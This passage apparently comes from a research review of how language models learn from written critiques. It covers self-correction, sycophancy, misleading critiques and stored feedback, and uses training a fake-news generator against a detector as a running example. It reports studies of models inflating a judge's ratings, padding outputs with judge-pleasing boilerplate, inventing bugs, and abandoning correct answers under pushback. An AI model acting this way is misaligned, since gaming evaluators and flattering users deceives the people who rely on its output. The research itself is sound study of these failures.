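Critiques of successes did not help, which suggests that the content of a critique matters. A critic seems to need a real failure to describe. Even useful critiques can do harm if the program keeps adding them to the prompt. In one example, accuracy rose to 88.9% and then fell to 73.2% after 12 steps, as the prompt grew to more than 1,000 tokens of special rules.

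### What the critic needs to read

Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, varied the examples that a model reads before it rewrites a prompt. Their search resembled GEPA, and Qwen3.5-9B both did the tasks and rewrote the prompts. In each of 20 rounds, the model used a prompt to answer 20 training questions, then wrote five new prompts, reading three of the results before writing each one. In most versions of the search, a new prompt advanced only if it beat the old one on those three questions. The final prompt was the one that scored best on a separate set of questions.

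LiveBench-Math had a large effect on the averages, so the last column leaves it out.

| What the rewriting model saw, or how the search differed | Average gain on five datasets (points) | Without LiveBench-Math (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| Balanced failures and successes | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| Random examples in alternate rounds | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Random examples, with a request to record subject knowledge | 4.6 | 2.6 |
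| No examples | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Random examples, with subject knowledge forbidden | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Random examples | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Random examples, with a model choosing among the new prompts | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| No examples, and no test on three questions | 1.4 | 0.0 |

The two simplest versions differed only in whether the rewriting model saw random examples. The average gain was slightly larger without them, at 4.5 points versus 3.6. Testing the new prompts before they went forward had a larger effect, raising the average gain without examples from 1.4 to 4.5 points.

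Failures did help on LiveBench-Math, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. Tested prompts written without examples reached 46.3%. That dataset requires exact answer formats, and the program cut off long responses, so some of the gain may have come from the kind of general instruction that Melcer and colleagues describe. On graduate-level science questions, showing only failures lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

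No strategy was best everywhere, and Zhou and Cheng ran only one search for each strategy and dataset. On the science questions, one search kept its initial prompt and still appeared to gain 1.1 points when they tested it again, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful. The study does show that selection by score can produce respectable gains without examples, though it doesn't show that examples are useless.

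Adding written feedback to a score can make results worse. *MoMHa* (2026), which optimizes the program around a language model, reached 41.0% accuracy on a text classification task with scores only, 34.9% with scores and a written summary, and 57.0% with full records of each attempt. A likely reason is that the summaries left out which step had failed.

### Problems that a model keeps failing

The best evidence that content matters comes from problems that more attempts rarely solve. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the Critique-GRPO paper, trained three models on mathematics with GRPO, then selected the training problems that each model still failed in all four attempts. For one 7-billion-parameter model, these made up 29% of the total. Each model revised its failed answers after reading one of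 three critiques.

| Critique | Qwen2.5-7B-Base: problems solved (%) | Qwen3-8B-Base: problems solved (%) | Qwen3-8B: problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The generated solution is incorrect" | 7.1 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| The same, with the correct final answer | 6.9 | 12.2 | 10.7 |
| Step-by-step analysis by GPT-4o | 55.4 | 67.0 | 20.0 |

The first row controls for the extra attempt and the knowledge of failure. The second shows that the final answer alone barely helped. The step-by-step critiques therefore helped because of what they explained. But in the example Zhang and colleagues print, GPT-4o outlines the correct method and ends with the right answer, so the model is partly following a worked solution.

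Critique-GRPO builds this revision into training:

1. The model writes several answers to a problem, and each gets a score and a critique.
2. If all the answers are wrong, the model revises them using the critiques.
3. The program adds a few revisions to the group, choosing correct ones first. The best ratio was one revision to seven original answers.
4. It applies the undivided form of GRPO to the whole mixed group.

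If seven ferry stories fail and one revision passes, the average reward is 0.125, so the revision gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. With only the seven failures, ordinary GRPO would provide no training signal, because every advantage would be zero.

The update also gives extra weight to words in the revision that the model would have been unlikely to write without the critique. If $p$ is the probability of such a word, the method replaces it in the objective by

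$$f(p)=\frac{p}{p+0.1}$$

The push on the word's log-probability is then proportional to $0.1p/(p+0.1)^2$. This is about 0.22 for a word with a probability of 0.05, but 0.09 for one at 0.9. The model therefore learns most from low-probability words, provided the revision was correct.

After training, the researchers tested the models on eight sets of mathematics and science questions, without critiques.

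| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base, average (%) | Qwen3-8B, average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, undivided form | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Critique-GRPO, bare verdict | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Critique-GRPO, verdict and answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critique | 47.1 | 68.3 |

Critiques that gave only a verdict produced about 40% to 45% of the improvement over GRPO. The rest depended on what else the critique contained. Tripling the critiques' length lowered the smaller model's average from 47.1% to 46.0%.

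For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, most of the gain over GRPO (3.7 of 4.4 points) came from two competitions with only 40 and 30 problems. On the other six tests, the average gain was one point. A good critique also evidently needs a good training method to have much effect. When the researchers added the parts of the method one at a time, learning from a randomly chosen revision added 0.6 points, preferring correct revisions added 0.7, and giving extra weight to unfamiliar words added 3.1. Those words appeared only because of the critiques, so the critiques contributed to that last gain too.

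Zhang and colleagues also report that training broke down when they inverted the critiques' verdicts. This seems to contradict Melcer and colleagues, who found that wrong answers did little harm. However, in Critique-GRPO the critique's verdict also determines the score, so inverting it may have corrupted both the critique and the score. Training a model's weights on false information is also riskier than adding it to a prompt, where the model may use only the general advice.

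### The same information in words and numbers

A study of robot control comes closest to giving the learner the same information in different forms. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a few expert demonstrations and many imperfect ones. A program wrote a description of each action, covering task progress, whether the action was good, and how to move. A small language model, the captioner, learned to predict these descriptions from the situation and the action.

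The researchers then used the captioner to train the policy. Let $l$ be the description of the expert's action $a_E$ in a situation $s$, and let $\hat a$ be the policy's own action. Apart from averaging, the added loss is

$$\max\left(0,\;\log\mu(l\mid s,a_E)-\log\mu(l\mid s,\hat a)\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the captioner's probability. The loss is zero once the policy's action fits the expert's description as well as the expert's action does. The policy gets no second attempt and no chance to select its best result, so those explanations don't apply.

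One comparison version reduced the descriptions to a single reward, and another reduced them to three category labels. The success rates below are averages over eight tasks, including parking a car and hammering a nail.

| Signal added to ordinary imitation | Simple policy (%) | Diffusion policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 79.1 |
| Single reward | 73.3 | 78.0 |
| Categories | 74.2 | 79.3 |
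| Words | 79.2 | 82.6 |

A diffusion policy starts from a random action and refines it in steps. With both kinds of policy, words matched or beat the single reward on every task. Words beat categories less consistently. With the simple policy, categories did better on two of the eight tasks, and hammering accounted for more than half of the words' average lead. Without the clean set of expert demonstrations, categories reached 88.7% on one version of a sweeping task, compared with 72.0% for words.

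Yang and colleagues also shuffled the descriptions so that they no longer matched the actions. On a task of putting a lid on a box, the simple policy succeeded 80.4% of the time with correct descriptions, 55.6% with shuffled ones and 54.8% with none. This is strong evidence that content caused the gain, because the shuffled text had the same form and vocabulary. The diffusion policy succeeded 69.2%, 62.4% and 64.8% of the time in the same three conditions, and these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

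These results may not carry over to a generator of fake news. Unlike text, a robot's movement is a set of continuous numbers, so the error can pass back from the captioner to the action. The descriptions also came from a program with direct access to details such as distances, and were more reliable than most critiques. When the language model o4-mini wrote them, its guidance on movement agreed with the program's only 18.8% of the time, and the simple policy's success rate fell to 55.2%.

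### What a readable critique can explain

A critique lets a reader see what the learner was told, and supporters often count this readability as an advantage. Xu and colleagues, for instance, describe the critiques in textual-gradient methods as interpretable. But reading a critique is different from knowing why the learner improved, as one of the most successful prompts in the experiments by Melcer and colleagues illustrates.

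The prompt was for Web of Lies, where "unknown" is occasionally the right answer. In one batch, the generator answered "unknown" to every puzzle. The critic wrongly claimed that one of these puzzles had a definite solution. The next critique turned this into a general rule that such puzzles always have definite answers, and the new prompt told the model never to accept "unknown" too early. The rule was false, but it raised accuracy because the model had been answering "unknown" far too often. Critiques that used the correct answers produced more accurate instructions, but the model often failed to follow them and scored lower.

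The model had learned to avoid an answer that was usually wrong, although someone reading the critique would have concluded that it had learned a fact about the puzzles. The researchers found which part of the prompt was responsible by testing the prompt with each section removed, and then with each section alone. They could tell where the rule came from by reading, but they needed an experiment to show that the rule caused the gain.

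Still, a critique lets a reader check things that a score doesn't. A reader can compare the ferry story's score of 0.12 with other scores and, over many stories, measure how often low scores go to fakes, but a single story's score offers nothing else to examine. With the critique, the reader can check whether the story mentions an unnamed inspector and whether other reports give a cause. The reader can also notice advice that would make the story true, or facts that the generator shouldn't have. Comparing the next draft with the critique shows whether the generator followed the advice.

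Testing whether the advice caused the improvement requires changing the advice and comparing the results. For a prompt, that means rewriting or deleting one instruction and rerunning the same tasks. For a model whose weights have changed, it means training a second copy on altered critiques, as Yang and colleagues did with shuffled descriptions.

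## Models that critique and revise their own output

RADAR uses the generator's own base model to write critiques, so it doesn't need a separate critic. Other systems go further and use a single model to write a draft, criticize it and revise it. Whether this helps depends on how well the model can recognize errors it has just made.

### Three early versions

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used three separate prompts to have one model write a draft, comment on it and rewrite it. The model could repeat the last two steps up to four times, with its earlier drafts and comments in view. Its weights did not change, and its own comments were the only feedback.

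Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks, with some of the largest gains on matters of taste. GPT-4's revised conversational replies won 74.6% of comparisons, against 25.4% for its first drafts. Accuracy on school mathematics hardly changed, rising from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT commented that everything looked good for 94% of the mathematics answers. The gains rose to more than five points when an outside source indicated which answers were wrong.

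Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, kept the lessons for later attempts. After a failure, the model wrote a note on what had gone wrong, and the next attempt started with up to three such notes in the prompt. The sign of failure came from a different source in each test:

- In a text game about household chores, a simple rule flagged attempts that kept repeating an action or took more than 30 actions.
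- In programming, the model wrote its own tests and ran them.
- On questions about Wikipedia articles, the program compared the answer with the correct one.

The agent completed 130 of the 134 household tasks within 12 rounds of attempts. It also solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without the method. On the Wikipedia questions, written notes raised accuracy eight points more than showing the model its last attempt did.

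*Constitutional AI* (2022) uses self-critique to make training data for a harmless assistant, without requiring people to label harmful outputs. The model answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer against one of a short list of written principles, and rewrites it. The developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In a later stage, a model uses the principles to choose the better answer in each pair, and those choices train a reward model that provides the score for reinforcement learning.

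### The case against self-correction

The main objection to self-correction has three steps:

1. A model that could recognize an error would often have avoided it. As Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ask, why wouldn't such a model give the right answer the first time?
2. A self-critique adds no new facts, because it comes from the same weights and the same question.
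3. The model therefore can't reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so revision may break right answers as well as fix wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It then revises all its answers, which fixes 6 and breaks 9, so it ends with 67. It fixed 20% of its wrong answers and broke only 13% of its right ones, but it had more right answers to break. If $a$ is the share of answers that start out right, $f$ the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and $b$ the share of right answers that it breaks, accuracy rises only if

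$$\frac{f}{b}>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

The fix rate has to be more than 2.3 times the break rate at 70% accuracy, and more than 19 times the break rate at 95%.

Now suppose the program has the correct answers and lets the model revise only its wrong ones. The same revisions would raise the total from 70 to 76. Huang and colleagues found that earlier studies had reported gains under this condition, and tested revision without the correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense.

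| Model and test | First answer (%) | Revised only while wrong (%) | All answers open to revision, one round (%) | Two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

GPT-3.5's gain from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA requires almost no skill at self-correction. Each question has five options, so after a wrong answer, two different random guesses among the other four would include the right one half the time. That alone would raise accuracy to 87.9%.

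The declines partly reflect the wording of the prompts, which told the model to find problems with its answer and so implied that there were some. When Huang and colleagues tried more neutral wording, one round of revision lowered the accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time, only slightly, from 91.5% on GSM8K to between 88% and 91%, a loss of one to seven answers out of 200. Llama 2 fell further, from 62.0% to between 43.5% and 58.0%.

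Huang and colleagues found another reason why earlier results had looked too good. Self-correction takes several calls to the model, which a developer could use for independent attempts instead. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

The other reason was weak first prompts. In one *Self-Refine* task, the model had to write text that used 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them. Self-correction raised concept coverage from 44% to 67% with seven model calls. Huang and colleagues added the missing instruction and got 81.8% with one call. Self-correction then lowered this to 75.1%.

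Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed this research in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and concluded that no major study had shown, under fair conditions, a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone. The Wikipedia test in *Reflexion* had relied on access to the correct answers. The first prompt in *Constitutional AI* hadn't asked for harmless answers, so some of the improvement from revision could have come from a better prompt. That criticism is weaker when applied to a training method, since the revised answers can be good training data either way.

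Kamoi and colleagues found that models could revise well when they had reliable feedback, but had difficulty writing such feedback on their own work. The mathematics results of Madaan and colleagues are consistent with this, because the model improved once something other than the model identified the wrong answers.

### When checking is easier than producing

The objection is weakest when an answer is easier to check than to produce. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of naming politicians born in New York, where a model can check each name separately.

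*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on five newer models, without outside feedback. One task was SAT, which asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Such values can be very hard to find but are simple to check. The paper also used multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The table shows some of the results as shares of all questions.

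| Model and task | Right at first (%) | Fixed (%) | Broken (%) | Right after revision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 92.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH | 84.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 85.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5 | 15.0 | 8.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 35.4 |

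On SAT, the models corrected many wrong answers and changed almost no right answers to wrong ones. On the other tasks, they made many more right answers wrong, and the gains were smaller or absent. DeepSeek's gain on Humanity's Last Exam is weak evidence that it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 17% of its wrong ones, and its score rose because so few of its initial answers were right.

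Within BBEH, task types with easily checked answers also tended to gain more. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with a majority vote over independent attempts, which might have done as well with the same number of calls.

Fake news is harder to check than SAT because no list of conditions defines a convincing story. The closest of the tested tasks is probably Codenames, a word game in which the model gives a one-word clue and many clues could work. When asked to revise, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. A request for revision can therefore make a model discard good work, although the other four models improved slightly.

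### Errors a model can see only in other people's text

The first step of the objection assumes that a model uses everything it knows when it writes. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by planting the same error in two places. In one version, a user's message asks for 1 + 1 and suggests that the answer is 3. In the other, the model's own reply begins with that answer, and the model continues from there. Tsui then compared how often the model reached the right answer:

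$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}$$

Fourteen models without special training in reasoning often failed to correct errors in their own replies, even though they knew enough to correct many of them. This blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, although the word supplied no new facts.

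Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had a small blind spot or none. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. The median example in typical fine-tuning data for ordinary models contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%.

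A scalar reward can teach a model to criticize itself in words. Reasoning models develop much of this habit through reinforcement learning on scores, with methods such as GRPO. These models correct some errors before finishing their first answer, which may be why a separate round of revision added little for the Gemini Pro models.

Planted errors are also easier for a model to recognize than its own. When Tsui took errors that models had made on their own and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They could have had the knowledge to fix more than that, but the objection seems to hold for many natural errors.

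### Outside evidence and trained self-correction

A failed software test or a retrieved article gives the model a fact it didn't have, so the second step of the objection no longer applies. Kamoi and colleagues found wide agreement that self-correction works with reliable evidence of this kind. They add that the model could also have used a search engine before writing its first draft, so an improvement after searching may not come from revising. Test results, by contrast, are available only after the model has written a program to run.

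Accurate evidence can still lead to a bad critique. Tayal and colleagues note that a model given a correct error message may attribute the error to the wrong part of the program.

Developers can also train models to correct themselves. Song and colleagues' models, for example, learned to predict a stronger critic's comments, which lets them write their own critiques at test time. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, trained the whole loop in February 2026:

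1. The model attempts a task and gets a reward and feedback from the environment.
2. If the attempt went badly, the model writes a reflection on what to change.
3. It tries again with the reflection in its prompt.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both attempts and the reflection, which gets the second attempt's reward.
5. The model also learns to imitate successful second attempts without seeing the reflection.

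The new method, which used five first attempts and five second attempts per task plus the reflections, was compared with GRPO using ten attempts per task. Two tasks were grid games. In Sokoban the model pushes boxes into place, and in FrozenLake it crosses ice without falling into a hole. The third was HotpotQA, the set of Wikipedia questions, with a search tool. The table gives the final average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the last column, the model saw its first attempt and a general request to improve, but wrote no reflection.

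| Model and task | GRPO | Full method | Without reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Olmo-3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Shi and colleagues report that their method raised reward by up to 0.81 on the games (from 0.06 to 0.87) and up to 0.11 on HotpotQA. It also reached higher rewards than GRPO in the same training time. About two-thirds of the largest gain remained without written reflections, so much of it came from the second attempt and the imitation. Still, reflections improved the results in all six cases.

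These gains don't show that a model can correct itself from its own knowledge. Shi and colleagues withheld the rules of the games, so each failed attempt gave the model new information, such as which symbol marked a hole, that it could record in its reflection. Useful reflections were also saved in a memory for later tasks, but Olmo did slightly better at Sokoban without this memory (0.24). Shi and colleagues suspect that the memory still held inaccurate early reflections.

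In *ReflectRL* (August 2026), Bi, Zhou and colleagues trained models to correct a stronger model's mistakes instead of their own. They collected 69,000 of DeepSeek-R1's failed solutions to mathematics problems. The model being trained made eight attempts at each problem, and some attempts started from a failed solution and a request to find and repair its errors. The share of attempts that started this way fell to zero during training, so by the end the model was solving problems directly.

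On six mathematics tests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 42.4% with this method and 37.0% with GRPO alone. When DAPO, a variant of GRPO, was used instead, the averages were 43.5% with the method and 38.4% without it. More than half of the gain over GRPO came from one test, Minerva, and the average gain on the other five was about three percentage points.

The model improved only a little by reflecting on its own failures, and reflecting on a weaker model's failures made it less accurate than solving the problem directly. A stronger model's failed solution typically contains more correct reasoning before the error, so it gives the model information it might not have produced itself, whereas the GRPO baseline got no help from DeepSeek-R1. These results support the view that self-critique is limited mainly by the critic's knowledge.

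### One model as both generator and detector

If one model plays both roles in an adversarial loop, the generator and the detector share their blind spots. Suppose the model writes 100 fake ferry stories, each with one flaw. When it reviews its drafts, it recognizes 60 of the flaws and repairs 50 of them. As the detector, it then catches the 10 stories whose flaws it recognized but failed to repair, and passes the other 90. The generator appears to succeed 90% of the time, but 40 of its stories still contain flaws that no critique has mentioned. A different detector might catch many of these.

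Adding more copies of the model as critics may not help. According to Tayal and colleagues, debate between models with the same biases tends to produce agreement without new insight.

Results from SALF, which uses a debate as its detector, are consistent with shared blind spots but don't prove them. DeepSeek V3 became much worse at detecting the fake stories after rewriting them, but so did GPT-4o mini, which apparently had no part in the rewriting. The rewritten stories may simply have been hard for this kind of detector.

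Tsui suggests passing one model's output to another as outside text, which could help with errors the second model knows how to correct. Fixing flaws it can't recognize requires other information. Retrieved articles can supply missing facts, and a model from another family or a separately trained critic may notice flaws that the second model misses.

RADAR's detector also gets information from labels, so it can learn to recognize a flaw that the generator's base model would overlook. The base model's critique may focus on something harmless, but the low score still shows that something is wrong with the draft. If some drafts happen to lack the flaw and score higher, GRPO can train the generator to avoid it, even though no critique identifies it.

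## Critiques that mislead the learner, and how critics are trained

A critic that overlooks a flaw gives the generator too little information, but a critic can also send it in the wrong direction. With the ferry story, this could happen in four ways:

- The critique is false. It complains that no such ferry company exists, although one does.
- The generator obeys when it shouldn't. Someone asks "Are you sure?" and it rewrites a sentence that was already convincing.
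- The revision pleases the judge without being better. The generator adds "according to documents" to every sentence because the judge rewards sourcing.
- The program stores a bad critique and shows it to the generator again with later stories.

### Invented faults

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family trained to review code. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so that the faults would be known. It gave the contractors access to a critic and asked them to check that the critic missed each new bug in at least one of three tries. On code with natural errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found more bugs than paid reviewers, who took about 50 minutes per program.

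CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques covered more of the real problems, but they were also more likely to contain invented bugs and trivial complaints. The researchers controlled this trade-off by searching over 28 samples for the critique with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model's score} + w\times\text{number of comments}$$

A higher $w$ favours thorough critiques but allows more false alarms. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* acknowledges that CriticGPT's suggestions are not always correct. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and invented fewer. They often deleted some of its comments, which no one does in an automated training loop.

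Newer models still give unsound reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, had models choose the better of two answers and explain the choice. They checked whether each explanation made the same main points as a human reviewer. Among correct choices, the explanation failed this check 26.1% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a specialized 7-billion-parameter judge. In one example, the judge said both answers about the French Revolution were accurate and picked the right one for its structure. The human reviewer had picked it because the other contained historical errors.

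These figures probably overstate how often critiques are wrong, because some of the failed explanations were true but trivial, and a human reviewer's points aren't the only valid ones. They still show that a correct verdict is weak evidence of a sound critique, since a judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time. In mathematics, where a lucky guess is unlikely, the researchers rarely found right answers with invalid reasoning.

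A critique can also be false because it approves a faulty draft. *DeepCritic* (2025) found that many critiques of mathematics solutions simply repeated the original reasoning and calculations, which made them poor at spotting wrong steps. To fix this, the paper trained the critic on a second round of critiques that examined the first ones and checked the solution in other ways.

Researchers also create false critiques on purpose. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to alter correct critiques of video captions, either by adding an invented point or by replacing a correct point with a plausible wrong one. If the ferry critique gains a false complaint about "Tuesday", the generator can still fix the problem with the inspector, but if that complaint replaces the one about the inspector, the real problem stays.

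### Obeying a wrong critique

A false critique does little harm if the model reading it can tell it's false. But models trained on human approval often defer to such critiques, a tendency called sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants factual and mathematical questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Admitting a mistake doesn't always lead to a new answer, but the assistants sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones, even after saying they were highly confident.

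Critics can be sycophantic too. AI assistants have given more positive feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. RADAR's critic receives the detector's probability before it explains the verdict, so a low probability might lead the critic to find fault with a good draft.

These assistants are old, and how often models yield to pushback now varies widely. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three small open models on questions they reliably answered correctly. Pushback with no content changed 38.6% of answers from Llama-3.1-8B, 10.7% from Mistral-7B and 0.8% from Gemma-2-9B.

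It's less clear whether a challenge that contains no information ever helps. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), it makes models abandon correct answers and doesn't lead them to fix wrong ones. But *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that it can help if the model can reason before answering again. A generator that must reply at once may therefore be more easily misled by such a challenge.

A critique with false reasons is much harder to resist than a challenge that gives no reasons. Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, gave a critic the wrong label for each question and had it write a critique based on that label. The same model then answered the question given the critique. The table compares its accuracy with no critique, with a critique based on the right label, and with the misleading critique.

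| Model and task | No critique (%) | Honest critique (%) | Misleading critique (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, sorting items by several conditions | 81.6 | 100.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5, matching medical articles to their sources | 90.0 | 98.4 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5, judging technical medical statements | 70.0 | 100.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout, sorting items by several conditions | 38.8 | 64.0 | 36.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout, matching medical articles to their sources | 85.6 | 90.0 | 71.6 |
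| Llama 4 Scout, judging technical medical statements | 72.4 | 95.2 | 27.2 |

GPT-5 could solve most of the sorting problems by itself, but it usually accepted a false critique of its answer. Each critique began by stating the supposedly correct answer, so the test partly measures trust in a source that seems to know the answer. A generator has similarly good reason to trust a critic that usually knows something about the detector.

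Llama 4 Scout resisted false critiques better on the medical statements and hardly reacted to them when sorting, but it also gained less from honest ones. Across six models and seven tasks, the models that reacted most to critiques tended to gain most from stored critiques compared with having no memory, with a moderate correlation of 0.40.

Training a model to resist pushback can therefore make it worse at correcting its own errors. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) proposes separately measuring how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back without evidence, and how often it corrects a wrong answer once it gets relevant evidence. A generator that ignored every critique would do perfectly on the first measure and fail the second.

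### Ignoring a right critique

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how fully models use good feedback. A solver had up to ten attempts at each problem. After every wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini used the correct answer, and a full solution if there was one, to explain what to fix. The solver then saw the explanation, with the final answer hidden if it appeared there.

Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below what a model could reach by following all the feedback. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15–25% below that level. The researchers had o4-mini classify the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, still failed. Depending on the task, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of the failures to the solver not using clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample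 of its classifications.

Some of this apparent resistance may be inability. On a task that applied the rules of base-16 multiplication to ordinary numbers, no model got above 20%, perhaps because the solvers couldn't carry out the correction. But on multiple-choice questions, models also kept returning to one or two options after being told those options were wrong, even though avoiding them takes no skill. It helped to sample 25 answers and discard those the model had already given, but this didn't close the gap. The study found no link between this failure and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps.

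Good feedback still helped. With ten attempts at each AIME problem, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% when it received explanations and 46.6% when it learned only that its answer was wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested feedback on 1,000 examples that were more natural than their planted errors. Feedback raised the share of problems that a large model fixed from 70% to 89%. A small model's share rose from 26% to 53%, so it still failed to fix almost half of the problems described to it.

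One likely reason models follow false critiques but ignore true ones is that Hassell and colleagues supplied an answer to copy, while Jiang and colleagues hid the answer and left the solver to redo the work. If so, a generator would readily follow advice to replace an inspector with an official, whether or not the advice is good, but would have more trouble following advice to restructure the story.

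### Higher ratings without better writing

A generator can follow a critique well and still not improve if the critic's standards are wrong. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* with 23 college application essays. One copy of a model rated an essay from 1 to 10 and wrote suggestions, another copy revised it, and they repeated this five times. Human readers with a background in the humanities rated every version by the same criteria.

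GPT-3.5's ratings rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. The two agreed only on grammar and punctuation, where both kept rising. No weights changed, so the generator exploited its judge using only the text in its prompt. GPT-4 also inflated its ratings, but the human ratings of its later essays improved too.

Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the earlier exchange, gave ratings close to the human ones. The judge's ratings were clearly inflated when it saw the same number of earlier rounds as the writer, and more so when they shared three rounds instead of one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the inflation was not statistically significant, although 23 essays are too few to rule out a smaller effect. The shared history may lead both copies to misread the criteria in the same way. An adversarial loop could reduce this risk by having each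 draft rated by a copy of the judge that hasn't seen the earlier rounds.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) later reported similar behaviour in a system that improves its own prompts. An optimizer rewrote a prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of terms the judge scored highly. This raised the score without adding any information. The judge was also less reliable than its developers had thought, agreeing with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories they had used to tune it but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

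### Wrong lessons in memory

A wrong critique affects more than one draft if the program saves it. Hassell and colleagues stored critiques of a model's answers to labelled questions. For each new question, the program retrieved the five most similar stored questions with their critiques, and added a summary of all the critiques as general advice. The retrieved examples and the summary together raised accuracy by an average of 8.1 percentage points compared with no memory.

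The summary could mislead even though the critic had seen the correct labels, since a critique can be right about one case but wrong as a general rule. On the medical statements, the summary alone made five of six models less accurate, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. With 250 test questions, any one of these drops could be chance, but the pattern fits the researchers' explanation that the questions have few facts in common.

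The critic sometimes also stuck to its own wrong answer after seeing the correct one, so the researchers made every critique begin by restating the correct answer. They didn't test what happens when false critiques remain in memory, but retrieval would multiply their effect. If one stored critique in 20 is false and each prompt includes five, about 23% of prompts will contain at least one false critique.

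With stored critiques, models also wrote about a third less reasoning before answering than with stored answers alone. This saves money, but a model that relies on a critique instead of working the problem out is less likely to detect that the critique is wrong.

### Rewarding a critic for the revision

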